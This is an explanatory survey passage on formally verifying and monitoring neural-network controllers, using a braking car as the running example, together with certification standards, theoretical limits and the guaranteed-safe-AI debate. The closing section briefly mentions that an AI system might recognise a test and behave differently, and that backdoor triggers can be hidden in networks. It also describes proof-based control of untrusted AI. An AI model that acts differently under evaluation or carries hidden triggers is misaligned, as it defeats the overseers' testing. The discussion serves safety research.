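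The check also differs from the proof obligation in that it uses the network's command, not the backup's. A one-second check was about right for a small car moving at up to 1.5 m/s. The car in the running example takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so the same check could raise the alarm too late.

On the small car's own computer, at most 0.03% of calculations took longer than 25 ms. The computer had no real-time operating system, so this measured rate doesn't give the upper bound that Δ requires.

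The check switched to the backup more often as uncertainty about the car grew. With an exact model and position, the vision network had control 80% of the time. With 45% uncertainty in the model's parameters, this fell to 38%. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, the figure fell to 1.6%.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use runtime checks so that the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance and can also be a neural network. They prove that the architecture is safe and apply it to simulated groups of F-16s. Pek and Althoff use a similar principle to check proposed trajectories.

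### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch gives the network either full control or none. A safety filter instead makes the smallest change to the network's command that keeps the system safe. One common filter uses a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in the states the filter must stay within. For the braking car, h can be the earlier barrier certificate with its sign reversed:

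h(d, v) = d − v²/14.78

At each step, the filter finds the command u that solves this problem:

minimise (u − u_net)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h and 0 ≤ u ≤ 1

Here u_net is the network's command, and α is a positive constant that limits how fast h may fall. At h = 0 it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative. For the car, the inequality becomes

u ≥ ( 7.39 · (1 − α · h / v) − 2.53 ) / 5.40

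With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter allows any braking command at 45 m from the obstacle. The smallest allowed command is 0.36 at 35 m, 0.70 at 30 m and 0.90 at 27.1 m. If the network already commands harder braking than the minimum, the filter changes nothing.

This calculation leaves out measurement error and delay, which engineers have to subtract from d, as in the switching rule. The inequality is for continuous control, so a controller that holds its command for 50 ms needs a version that compares one step with the next, such as h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now), with γ between 0 and 1.

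The guarantee also requires that some allowed command exists wherever h is zero or positive. The car meets this condition because it never needs more than 0.9. For more complicated machines, the main difficulty is finding a suitable h.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, train a network to provide this function. The network estimates the smallest safety margin the machine will have over the coming steps, assuming the best control and the worst disturbances. Their racing-car filter uses an overhead map of 128 by 128 pixels and a few measurements, such as speed.

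The simulation tests paired the filter with a poorly tuned conventional controller, chosen as a deliberately weak test case. In 50 trials of 40 seconds each, the filtered car had no collisions on familiar or new tracks, at an average speed of over 9 m/s. Without the filter, 56% of trials on familiar tracks and 48% on new ones ended in a collision. At 95% confidence, 50 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6% per trial.

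A physical car with the filter then drove ten laps at an average of 1.07 m/s without a collision, despite a delay of about 50 ms. Without the filter, it collided three times in its first lap.

These results are strong evidence that the filter helps, but a learned h doesn't provide the proof that the method needs. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a racing car example in which an older training method produced a function that measured only the current margin and did not account for what would happen next. A filter that used this function would classify the car two feet from the wall as safe.

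### Shields for learned policies

A shield restricts a policy to actions that a formal model shows to be safe. Engineers compute it before the system runs:

1. Divide the possible states into a finite number of cells, and list where each action could lead.
2. Mark the cells in which the system has already failed.
3. Mark every other cell in which each available action could lead to a marked cell, and repeat until nothing changes.
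4. In each unmarked cell, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a marked one.

Suppose that at each step a car can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and then moves as many cells as its new speed. It is moving at speed 2, four cells from a wall. If it speeds up to 3, it ends up one cell from the wall and must move at least two cells on the next step, so it crashes. If it keeps its speed, it ends up two cells away and can still stop. The shield therefore removes "speed up" and leaves the other two actions.

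Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers often use shields during reinforcement learning so that the policy can explore without causing failures. A policy trained this way may come to depend on its shield and be unsafe without it.

The calculation covers every policy, however large, but the model has to be small because each extra variable multiplies the number of cells, as in model checking. The shield also has to be given the correct cell for the car, so a wrong distance estimate can make it allow the wrong action.

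### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike those in the training data. It scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm if the score is higher than, for example, 99% of the scores from a set of ordinary inputs.

At 20 Hz, that threshold gives a false alarm every five seconds on average, even in familiar conditions. Engineers can require three alarms in a row, but this adds 100 ms to Δ, and a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in that time.

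A low novelty score doesn't prove that the distance error is below 2 m, because a vision network can make a serious error on an ordinary image. It can also estimate distance correctly in snow, even if its training data included none.

The network can also estimate its own uncertainty. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) do this in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, using a network that locates known points on a runway, such as its corners. They warn that the network can be both confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images, so they add a geometric check.

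A program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the points, then computes where the points should appear in the image. It is meant to reject the result if the computed points differ from the original points by more than the network's estimated uncertainty allows. GPS receivers use a similar check to detect faulty satellite signals.

Four runway corners provide eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns. A check that uses the two extra coordinates can reveal a misplaced corner. But if all four corners are shifted to where they would appear from further left, they still fit a runway perfectly, and the check accepts the wrong position.

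### When the monitor uses the same camera

The braking car's switch has the same weakness. Suppose the obstacle is 28 m away, but glare makes the vision network estimate 60 m. If the decision module uses that estimate, it leaves the network in control because 60 m is above the 30.2 m threshold. The switching rule is correct, but the assumption that e is at most 2 m is false. Simplex removes the need for a proof about the controller, but it still depends on a reliable distance estimate.

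The racing-car experiments don't test this problem fully. Musau and colleagues assumed that the program knows the other cars' positions and speeds. Feng and colleagues used external motion-capture cameras to locate their physical car, because position estimates from its own laser scanner drifted at higher speeds.

One remedy is to give the monitor different sensors. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a network uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's position using GPS, inertial sensors and a conventional image-processing program. Other software selects the most reliable estimate and orders the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or stop. Tools generated this software from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

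The team deliberately tested the system with badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and then steered the aircraft at 4 pm. Another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases to keep the aircraft safe. These demonstrations show that the design can work, but they don't measure how often it would fail.

The monitors aren't fully independent of the camera either. The image-processing monitor uses camera images, and the system uses that monitor's estimate to correct the GPS position, so a camera error could affect the GPS monitor. Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can use GPS for taxiing, but GPS can't detect a pedestrian.

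*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance demonstration with a test aircraft and an intruder. A neural planner and a backup planner each propose a route, and a separate program compares both with the intruder's predicted path before choosing one. The tests included a deliberately defective network. The intruder's position came from its own radio broadcasts, so camera errors couldn't affect the position data, but this method works only for aircraft that broadcast their position.

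Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone tests in which the assurance software runs independently of the autopilot. This separation protects the assurance software from faults in the autopilot, but not from errors in a sensor that both use.

Different sensors can also fail in the same conditions. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if all the misses happen in heavy rain, which accounts for 1% of driving, each sensor misses one obstacle in ten during that rain. Both would then miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000 overall, even if their failures in rain were independent.

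Another remedy is to assume a larger error. Raising e from 2 to 5 m moves the switching distance from 30.2 to 33.2 m, which covers more camera errors but makes the backup intervene earlier. A 5 m bound still wouldn't cover the 32 m error caused by glare.

A degraded mode reduces the harm an error can do. At 10 m/s the car needs only 6.3 m to stop and travels 1.5 m during the delay. A threshold of 30.2 m would then allow for an error of 22.4 m. The slow mode in the taxiing demonstration has the same benefit and also gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

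### False alarms and missing safe states

Cofer's team included the slow mode partly to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway. On a road, a false alarm can cause a crash. For example, the backup might brake fully from 20 m/s for an obstacle that isn't there while another car follows 15 m behind at the same speed. If the second car has the same brakes and its driver takes one second to react, it needs 20 m more than the first car to stop, so it hits the first car. A proof that full braking is a safe backup must therefore include the traffic behind.

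Some systems cannot simply stop. An aircraft in flight, for example, needs another route it can fly. Phan and colleagues tested their design on an artificial pancreas, which controls insulin delivery. Switching off the insulin prevents an overdose, but the patient's blood sugar can then rise to a dangerous level.

A system that has a safe stopping state may still be unable to reach it in time. Musau and colleagues describe a case in which another car swerves into the path of the controlled vehicle, and every possible trajectory then ends in a collision. Ruling out such states completely would require predicting everyone's movements over an unlimited time.

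Driving more slowly can prevent some of these collisions. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car can't stop in time, because it needs 25.2 m even with no delay. At 15 m/s the switching distance is 18.4 m, so the backup could still stop the car, but the car would have to slow down before the pedestrian appeared.

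## What evidence do certification rules ask for?

Monitors, proofs and test results help get a system into service only if whoever approves it accepts them as evidence. For aircraft, that is a regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while in Europe an authority approves each vehicle type. Engineers in both industries follow standards designed for software that people write line by line.

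### Why weights don't fit the software rules

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, relies on traceability. Engineers must link every requirement to the code that implements it, to show that nothing is missing. They must also link the code back to requirements, to show that the program does only what the requirements specify.

An engineer can easily trace a line of code such as "if the gap is under 30 metres, brake" to a requirement about stopping, but not the braking network's 122,000 weights and biases, because a single weight can affect the braking command at many distances and speeds. In the code ACETONE generates, an engineer can match each loop to a layer, but no requirement corresponds to a layer either.

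DO-178C also uses structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run. Code that no test reaches may point to a missing requirement or an unwanted function. For the 30-metre rule, full coverage takes one test on each side of 30 m. A network does the same arithmetic for every input, so a single test can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

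A stricter measure could require tests that turn each ReLU unit on at least once and off at least once. In the two-unit network used earlier, the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) meet this requirement. But neither input lies in the half of the input square where one unit is on and the other is off, so the tests could miss a fault there.

Formal analysis can find some of the unintended behaviour that coverage no longer reveals. Cofer describes a study of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. The analysis showed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. It also showed that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. Such an analysis finds unwanted behaviour only where someone has written a property that rules it out.

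### What aviation rules say

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows engineers to use formal analysis as evidence if they justify that the method is sound. A proof could show that a neural network meets a written requirement, but it wouldn't supply the missing links from the network's weights to requirements.

Aviation standards grade software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A for a catastrophe to level D for a minor effect. Level C covers major effects that are less severe than a serious hazard.

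SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 or ED-324. Their joint committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why engineers can't reliably use existing standards for machine learning.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, limits the first issue to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any function above level C. The braking network would fall outside this scope because Cai and Koutsoukos trained it by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for the second issue. It would also be excluded because an aircraft function as critical as a car's brakes would be above level C.

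The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second for March 2026. The presentation gave a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE listed 31 December 2026. Both sources date from 2025, and whether the standard has since been published is unconfirmed.

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper sets objectives for systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA doesn't treat it as definitive guidance, but can refer to it in individual certification projects until formal rules replace it. Bezzecchi and colleagues list some of the objectives:

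- Applicants must give a quantified bound on how well the network generalises to inputs outside its training data.
- They must show that small disturbances and unusual conditions don't cause unacceptable outputs.
- They must show that converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade its behaviour.

Verifiers can address the second objective directly, and the third raises the questions about rounding and quantisation discussed earlier. EASA does not require a formal proof for any of these objectives, although it is exploring formal methods as an acceptable way to meet its objectives. For now, it won't accept learned components at levels A or B. Putting a network inside a larger system, for example behind a runtime monitor, doesn't automatically lower the level of assurance the network needs.

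The FAA decides case by case. It expects applicants to define requirements for a trained model's precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence and sensitivity to input changes, and for the completeness of its data. A proof of local robustness is direct evidence about sensitivity, but expected error and confidence are statistical.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process rather than the finished network. That view could favour proofs, because a proof concerns the trained network itself and holds regardless of how it was trained.

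Another option is to argue directly that the finished product has the properties it must have. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply this approach, called Overarching Properties, to a system that aligns an aircraft with a runway. Engineers argue that the specification captures what people want, that the product meets it, and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. A proof could help show that the product meets its specification, but not that the specification is right.

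### What road-vehicle standards say

ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error. It grades them from A to D, with D the most demanding, according to the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. For grades C and D, the 2018 edition rates formal verification of software units as "recommended", which is weaker than the "highly recommended" it gives to inspection by people.

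ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. If glare makes a working vision network estimate a distance of 28 m as 60 m, the error comes from the limits of the design. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such errors, test the system in them, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also addresses hazardous situations that nobody has yet identified. A proof helps little with these, because it covers only the situations its model includes.

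ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. Engineers must set safety requirements for the learned component and its data, then build an argument, supported by evidence, that the component meets them.

Two broader documents describe techniques. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but doesn't require this assessment before a car can be sold. Martín and colleagues note that ISO/IEC TR 5469 proposes running several different networks and taking a vote. Voting can correct an isolated error, but networks trained on similar images may all miss the same obstacle.

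The table summarises the role of proofs under each set of rules.

| Rules | Status | Role of formal proof | What a proof could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | In use | Accepted as evidence | Software meets its written requirements |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft in 2025 | Not required in the published outline | Stability and absence of unintended behaviour |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance, not yet formal rules | Under study as an accepted method | Stability, robustness and intended behaviour |
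| FAA case-by-case approval | In use | Not required | Sensitivity to changes in the input |
| ISO 26262 | In use | Recommended at grades C and D | Software units meet their specifications |
| ISO 21448 | In use | Not required | Safe behaviour in situations that engineers can model |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification, 2024 | Not required | Safety requirements for the learned component |

### A network that predicts when a bearing will wear out

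In a joint project called ForMuLA, EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace tested how proofs could fit into certification. They published their report in April 2023. They studied a network that estimates a part's remaining useful life, such as how much longer a bearing will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error can't directly disturb a flight, but an estimate that is too long could leave a worn part in service.

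The network is convolutional and takes readings from a window of time. For example, 20 measures of the bearing's condition, each taken at 20 moments, make 400 inputs. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) released the estimator as a test problem for verifiers. Its networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. They are similar in size to the braking network but have at least 200 times as many inputs.

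The benchmark has three types of property. In the formulas below, f(x) is the estimated life for readings x:

- Robustness, which Collins also calls stability, means that a small change in the readings causes only a small change in the estimate: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ close to x.
- Monotonicity means that readings that indicate more wear never produce a longer estimate: f(x′) ≤ f(x) if x′ shows more wear than x.
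- An if-then property gives a range for the output when the inputs are in stated ranges. For example, if vibration stays above a certain level throughout the window, the estimate must be under 50 hours.

The robustness and monotonicity properties compare two runs of the network, which the standard file format couldn't express at the time. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced them with local properties around points from the test data, where the first run's output is a known number. If that output is 120 hours, local monotonicity requires the estimate to be at most 120 hours for every set of readings in a box on the "more wear" side of the point. Ordinary verifiers can check properties of this form.

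Kirov and colleagues combine abstract interpretation, which bounds the output as the set-based verifiers described earlier do, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They conclude that the approach can be applied to this network.

Like the boxes around single images, these local properties leave most of the input space uncovered. Most of the uncovered inputs would never occur, because a bearing's readings at successive moments are related. But nobody has shown that the boxes cover the inputs that do occur, and Kirov and colleagues leave the analysis of this gap to future work. An if-then property can cover a much larger region, but the property becomes harder to prove as its ranges widen.

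In its summary of the joint report, EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of its key objectives. The project also used statistical methods to check data quality. However, EASA says the tools still need to scale better and apply more widely, especially for networks with many inputs. The report doesn't recommend a particular tool, and the summary doesn't state how many properties the tools proved.

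This is good evidence that engineers can turn some certification objectives into properties that a verifier can check. It is weaker evidence that a regulator would accept the resulting proofs for a flight-critical function, because the example was a maintenance aid and no approval depended on the outcome. By 2025, verifiers could routinely attempt the same problem. Kaulen and colleagues list at least four tools that entered the benchmark that year, including α,β-CROWN and PyRAT.

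### Checking a network over its whole input range

For networks with only a few inputs, Collins has since described a method that avoids test points. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) considers networks that approximate a known function. Because the correct output is defined for every input, engineers can directly specify that the network's error must stay below a limit.

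The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove this property in each one. Where the proof fails, engineers obtain more data and divide the region further. Clavière reports that this worked for an avionics function, which isn't named in the description of the talk. A successful proof bounds the error on inputs that were not in the training data, as EASA's objective on generalisation requires. Engineers can usually bound this error only statistically.

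The number of regions multiplies with each input, so the method could suit the braking network's two inputs but not the bearing network's 400. The braking network would also need a reference function that defines the correct command at every distance and speed, which reinforcement learning doesn't provide.

### Whether a proof has ever secured an approval

No aviation product in service appears to have been approved on the basis of a proof about its neural network, and none of the road-vehicle standards above requires such a proof for approval. The closest known case is another Collins network, which recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and the pilot always decides whether to follow its advice, so it is at level D.

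The FAA and Collins agreed on a method for showing that this network complies with the rules. The FAA's approval of the method is a step towards approving a product that uses the network. The evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe consists of the network's design and intended operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results. They don't mention a formal proof. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the goal was "to test the certification path itself", and that the work with the FAA took over a year.

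Under the current rules, a proof could add to the case for approval mainly at level C. At level D, regulators treat the software largely as a black box, so tests against its requirements can be enough. At levels A and B, where testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates required, neither EASA's current policy nor the ED-324 draft allows learned components.

In 2023, Cofer proposed a different boundary that would allow a neural network even in a level A function, provided the network had only a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a known range. Engineers would have to use formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing to justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. Networks that process images would still be excluded. In the braking car, the network that turns distance and speed into a command might therefore qualify, but the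 one that estimates the distance would not.

Regulators have reason to be more cautious about learned components, because they have little experience of them in service and a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify. The second reason is weaker when a network approximates a known function and a verifier has bounded its error over the whole input range. Any deviation from the function larger than the bound would have made the proof fail, even if nobody had anticipated it.

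## Which limits are fundamental and which are practical?

Better tools could remove some of the obstacles to verifying a car that contains a neural network. Others would remain even with unlimited computing power, because a proof covers only a model of the road and because some goals have no agreed definition.

### Why checking a network can take so long

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer when given the right evidence. It is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe none exists.

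Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has a counterexample, meaning an input that meets given linear conditions and produces an output that meets other linear conditions.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", that must all hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, that clause becomes

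1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

This is 0 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only case that breaks the clause, and 1 in every other case. The network adds up the clauses, so the total equals the number of clauses only if all of them hold. A network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, so it needs one more output for each variable x:

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

Between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends. So if a verifier could always decide quickly whether these outputs can all be zero while the clauses reach their full total, it could solve any such puzzle quickly.

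Guy Katz and colleagues had published a similar proof in 2017, but the test they used to rule out fractions accepted every number between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard when the weights take only three different values.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Once a verifier fixes which side of zero each unit's input is on, only linear inequalities remain, and it can solve those in polynomial time. If the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, it can solve the whole problem in polynomial time.

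Proving a property is harder in one respect than refuting it, because a proof has to cover every input, while a refutation needs only one counterexample. Most researchers expect that some problems have short evidence for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers. If so, some true properties of networks have no short proof in any system whose proofs a computer can check quickly.

These are worst-case results, and the puzzles need one network input per variable. The braking network has only two inputs. Each of the 400 units in its first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line across the input rectangle, and 400 lines cut a rectangle into at most 80,201 pieces. The 300 units in the second layer can cut each piece into at most 45,151 smaller ones. This gives at most about 3.6 billion pieces in total, compared with 2^700, or about 5 · 10^210, on-off combinations of the 700 units.

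### What convex relaxations cannot do

Most verifiers avoid enumerating cases by enclosing each undecided ReLU in a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The tightest such region for a single unit is a triangle, and one of its sides is the upper line from the linear relaxation.

In the two-unit network used earlier, the linear relaxation gave y ≤ 3, although the true maximum is 2. When x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, both units receive 1 and the triangle allows each to output 1.5. No convex relaxation that encloses the units separately can therefore give a tighter bound over the whole square. Hadi Salman and colleagues called this limit a "convex relaxation barrier" in 2019. In large experiments, they found that computing the best possible bounds of this type narrowed the gap only slightly.

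Enclosing both units together gives y ≤ x1 + 1, and so the exact bound of 2. Enclosing all the units of a whole network together would also be exact, but computing that enclosure is as hard as the original problem. Branch and bound gets past the barrier but can take exponential time.

Training can tighten the bounds but can't always make them exact. Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that for some simple functions, such as the maximum of two numbers, every ReLU network that computes the function has at least one box of inputs on which single-unit relaxations give inexact bounds.

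### Why some questions about a loop have no general method

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long the program runs. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that it is undecidable whether a system with a neural controller ever reaches a given set of states, if the system's running time has no limit.

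A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each. Applying such a function repeatedly can simulate a computer. Schilling and Zimmermann use a two-counter machine, a simple computer that stores two whole numbers. Each line of its program adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero.

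The state of the control system consists of the line number p and the counters c and d. The network needs a value t that is 1 on line k and 0 on every other line. One formula for it is

t = ReLU(p − k + 1) − 2 · ReLU(p − k) + ReLU(p − k − 1)

If line k adds 1 to c, the new value is c + t. If it subtracts 1, the new value is ReLU(c − t). If it jumps to line j when c is zero, the next line number is

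p + 1 + (j − k − 1) · ReLU(t + ReLU(1 − c) − 1)

The network computes each step of a two-counter machine, and the plant only stores the network's output as the next state. The system reaches the last line of the machine's program exactly when the machine stops. No algorithm can decide for every two-counter machine whether it will stop, so none can decide for every system of this kind whether it will reach that line. This holds even for networks with whole-number weights, three inputs and outputs, and six hidden layers, and for a single starting state.

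*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) similarly shows that it is undecidable whether a linear system with a ReLU controller always settles at its target. As a result, there can be no general formula for how high the degree of a polynomial certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, may need to be. A failed search at one degree therefore does not settle whether the system is stable.

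### What the theorems leave open

The braking car stops within 238 steps. Its equations of motion are linear, so an engineer can write out all 238 steps as one network with about 167,000 ReLU units. The verification question is then decidable, though possibly slow to answer.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that safety is undecidable in general, even over a fixed period, if the equations of motion are nonlinear, as they are for ACAS Xu. Tools therefore compute enclosures instead of exact answers.

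Allowing a small tolerance can also make a problem decidable. Suppose the verifier must either prove that the car never touches the obstacle or report that it comes within 1 cm of it. If the smallest gap is between 0 and 1 cm, either answer counts as correct. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proved in 2012 that a large class of problems with nonlinear functions becomes decidable with this kind of tolerance, provided that all the variables are bounded.

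The counter machine also relies on exact numbers of unlimited size. A program that stores three 32-bit numbers has 2^96 possible states, so a search could in principle answer every question about it, although 2^96 states are far too many to check one by one.

Undecidability also limits the verification of ordinary software. Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that every verification tool has to give up full automation, the ability to handle all programs, or the guarantee of always reaching the right answer. Aircraft engineers still use such tools, including Astrée, which checks programs of a few million lines for certain errors with very few false alarms. Neural networks are harder to verify than other software largely because of their size, their many inputs and the lack of a specification. Undecidability doesn't explain the difference,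 since it applies to both.

Network size is partly a practical limit, because engineers can choose smaller networks or train networks to be easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues still describe very large networks as out of reach for verification in 2026.

### The gap between the model and the world

Every proof about a car rests on assumptions about the brakes, the camera and the behaviour of other people, and only measurements can show whether those assumptions are true.

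Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple way to account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million, a 238-step stop is safe with probability 99.98%. For an hour of driving at 20 Hz, which has 72,000 steps, the probability is 93%. ε has to be estimated from data, which is difficult because rare failures are hard to measure.

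Engineers can weaken an assumption instead of estimating how often it fails. They could prove that the car stops for every deceleration between 6 and 8 m/s², which covers some wet roads as well as dry ones, but the car would then have to brake earlier. If the model also allowed for ice, other drivers breaking the law and a failed camera, the car might be provably safe only when parked. Engineers can therefore narrow the gap between the model and the real world, but they can't close it by proof alone.

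### Aims without an agreed definition

Nobody can write "detect every pedestrian" as a condition on pixels, although people usually agree on who is a pedestrian. "Never give harmful advice" is even harder to specify because people also disagree about what counts as harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything people might want in every context). Most properties in vehicle verification are at level 3, which consists of hand-written rules for limited aims such as avoiding a collision. At level 4, a logical formula may use a neural network to recognise a concept such as "pedestrian". This makes the property precise, but a proof would show only that the car avoids whatever the network labels as a pedestrian.

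An AI model that looks up the consequences of its advice would need a detailed model of the world. The alternative is to require that it never give advice it "believes" is harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box model.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using proof to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks. They argue that even a far more intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, and that a simple, trusted machine can check a proof with little computation. People could therefore require an untrusted AI to supply a safety proof with every program or action it proposes, and computer chips would run only programs that come with such a proof.

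Under this plan, a neural network would discover a method and other software would turn it into ordinary code with a proof, so the programs in use would generally not be neural networks. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small example, in which software extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network, wrote it in Python and proved with the verification language Dafny that it adds all numbers correctly. This avoids the difficulty of verifying large networks, but a program that finds pedestrians would still need an exact definition of its task, which addition already has.

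Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more general scheme with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that people can audit.

The best argument for proof over testing is that a proof covering every input doesn't depend on testers being more skilled than attackers. Testers can miss a dangerous input that an attacker later finds, and someone can build a trigger into a network and make it cryptographically hard to detect. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

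*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by supporters of the scheme, says the two most substantial critiques are Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

Critics mainly object that the most serious threats involve systems that nobody can model well enough. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that DNA synthesizers should refuse to run without a proof of safety. To prove that a new sequence is harmless, a verifier would need a model of its effects on the human body. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Critics also note that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the physical machine matches the design, so inspectors would have to check that.

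Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and offer three answers. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by a known amount. Second, if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate model of the relevant part of the world must be possible. Third, every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions, and a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit.

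The second answer is the weakest. A planner needs only one plan that works and can correct mistakes as it goes, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every outcome. The third is right about assumptions, but a real car can be tested without equations for its tyres. Martinez Suñe adds that the scheme doesn't need a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. This answers critics who read the scheme as a promise of certainty. But even a small probability has to be estimated from a model or from data, and both are poor for new DNA sequences.

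A cautious model can avoid the need for prediction. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could make only sequences from a list that experts have already judged safe. Proving that its software follows the list is realistic, but the machine would be of little use for research on new sequences. Human behaviour is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could allow for every possible human response instead of predicting one. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could set such bounds on human psychology. If the model allows a reader to do anything after reading a message, it allows harm after every message, so no message can be proved safe.

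In simple settings, the results for vehicles show that useful enclosures are feasible and that monitoring during operation is useful even alongside a proof. Pek and Althoff's enclosures of other traffic were tight enough for a real car to drive with, and a monitor can detect when one of the proof's assumptions fails. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* disputes both points, calling it "risible" to claim that useful enclosures are feasible and saying that monitoring would be pointless if a guarantee really existed.

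Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry take a middle position in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*. They agree that it may be impossible to specify perception tasks formally, and that a car's designers may not even know how many other road users to model. They recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of each learned part, and stating assumptions about the surroundings explicitly and checking them during operation. Seshia also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so the two positions overlap. The disagreement is about how far the approach can extend beyond machines with known physics.

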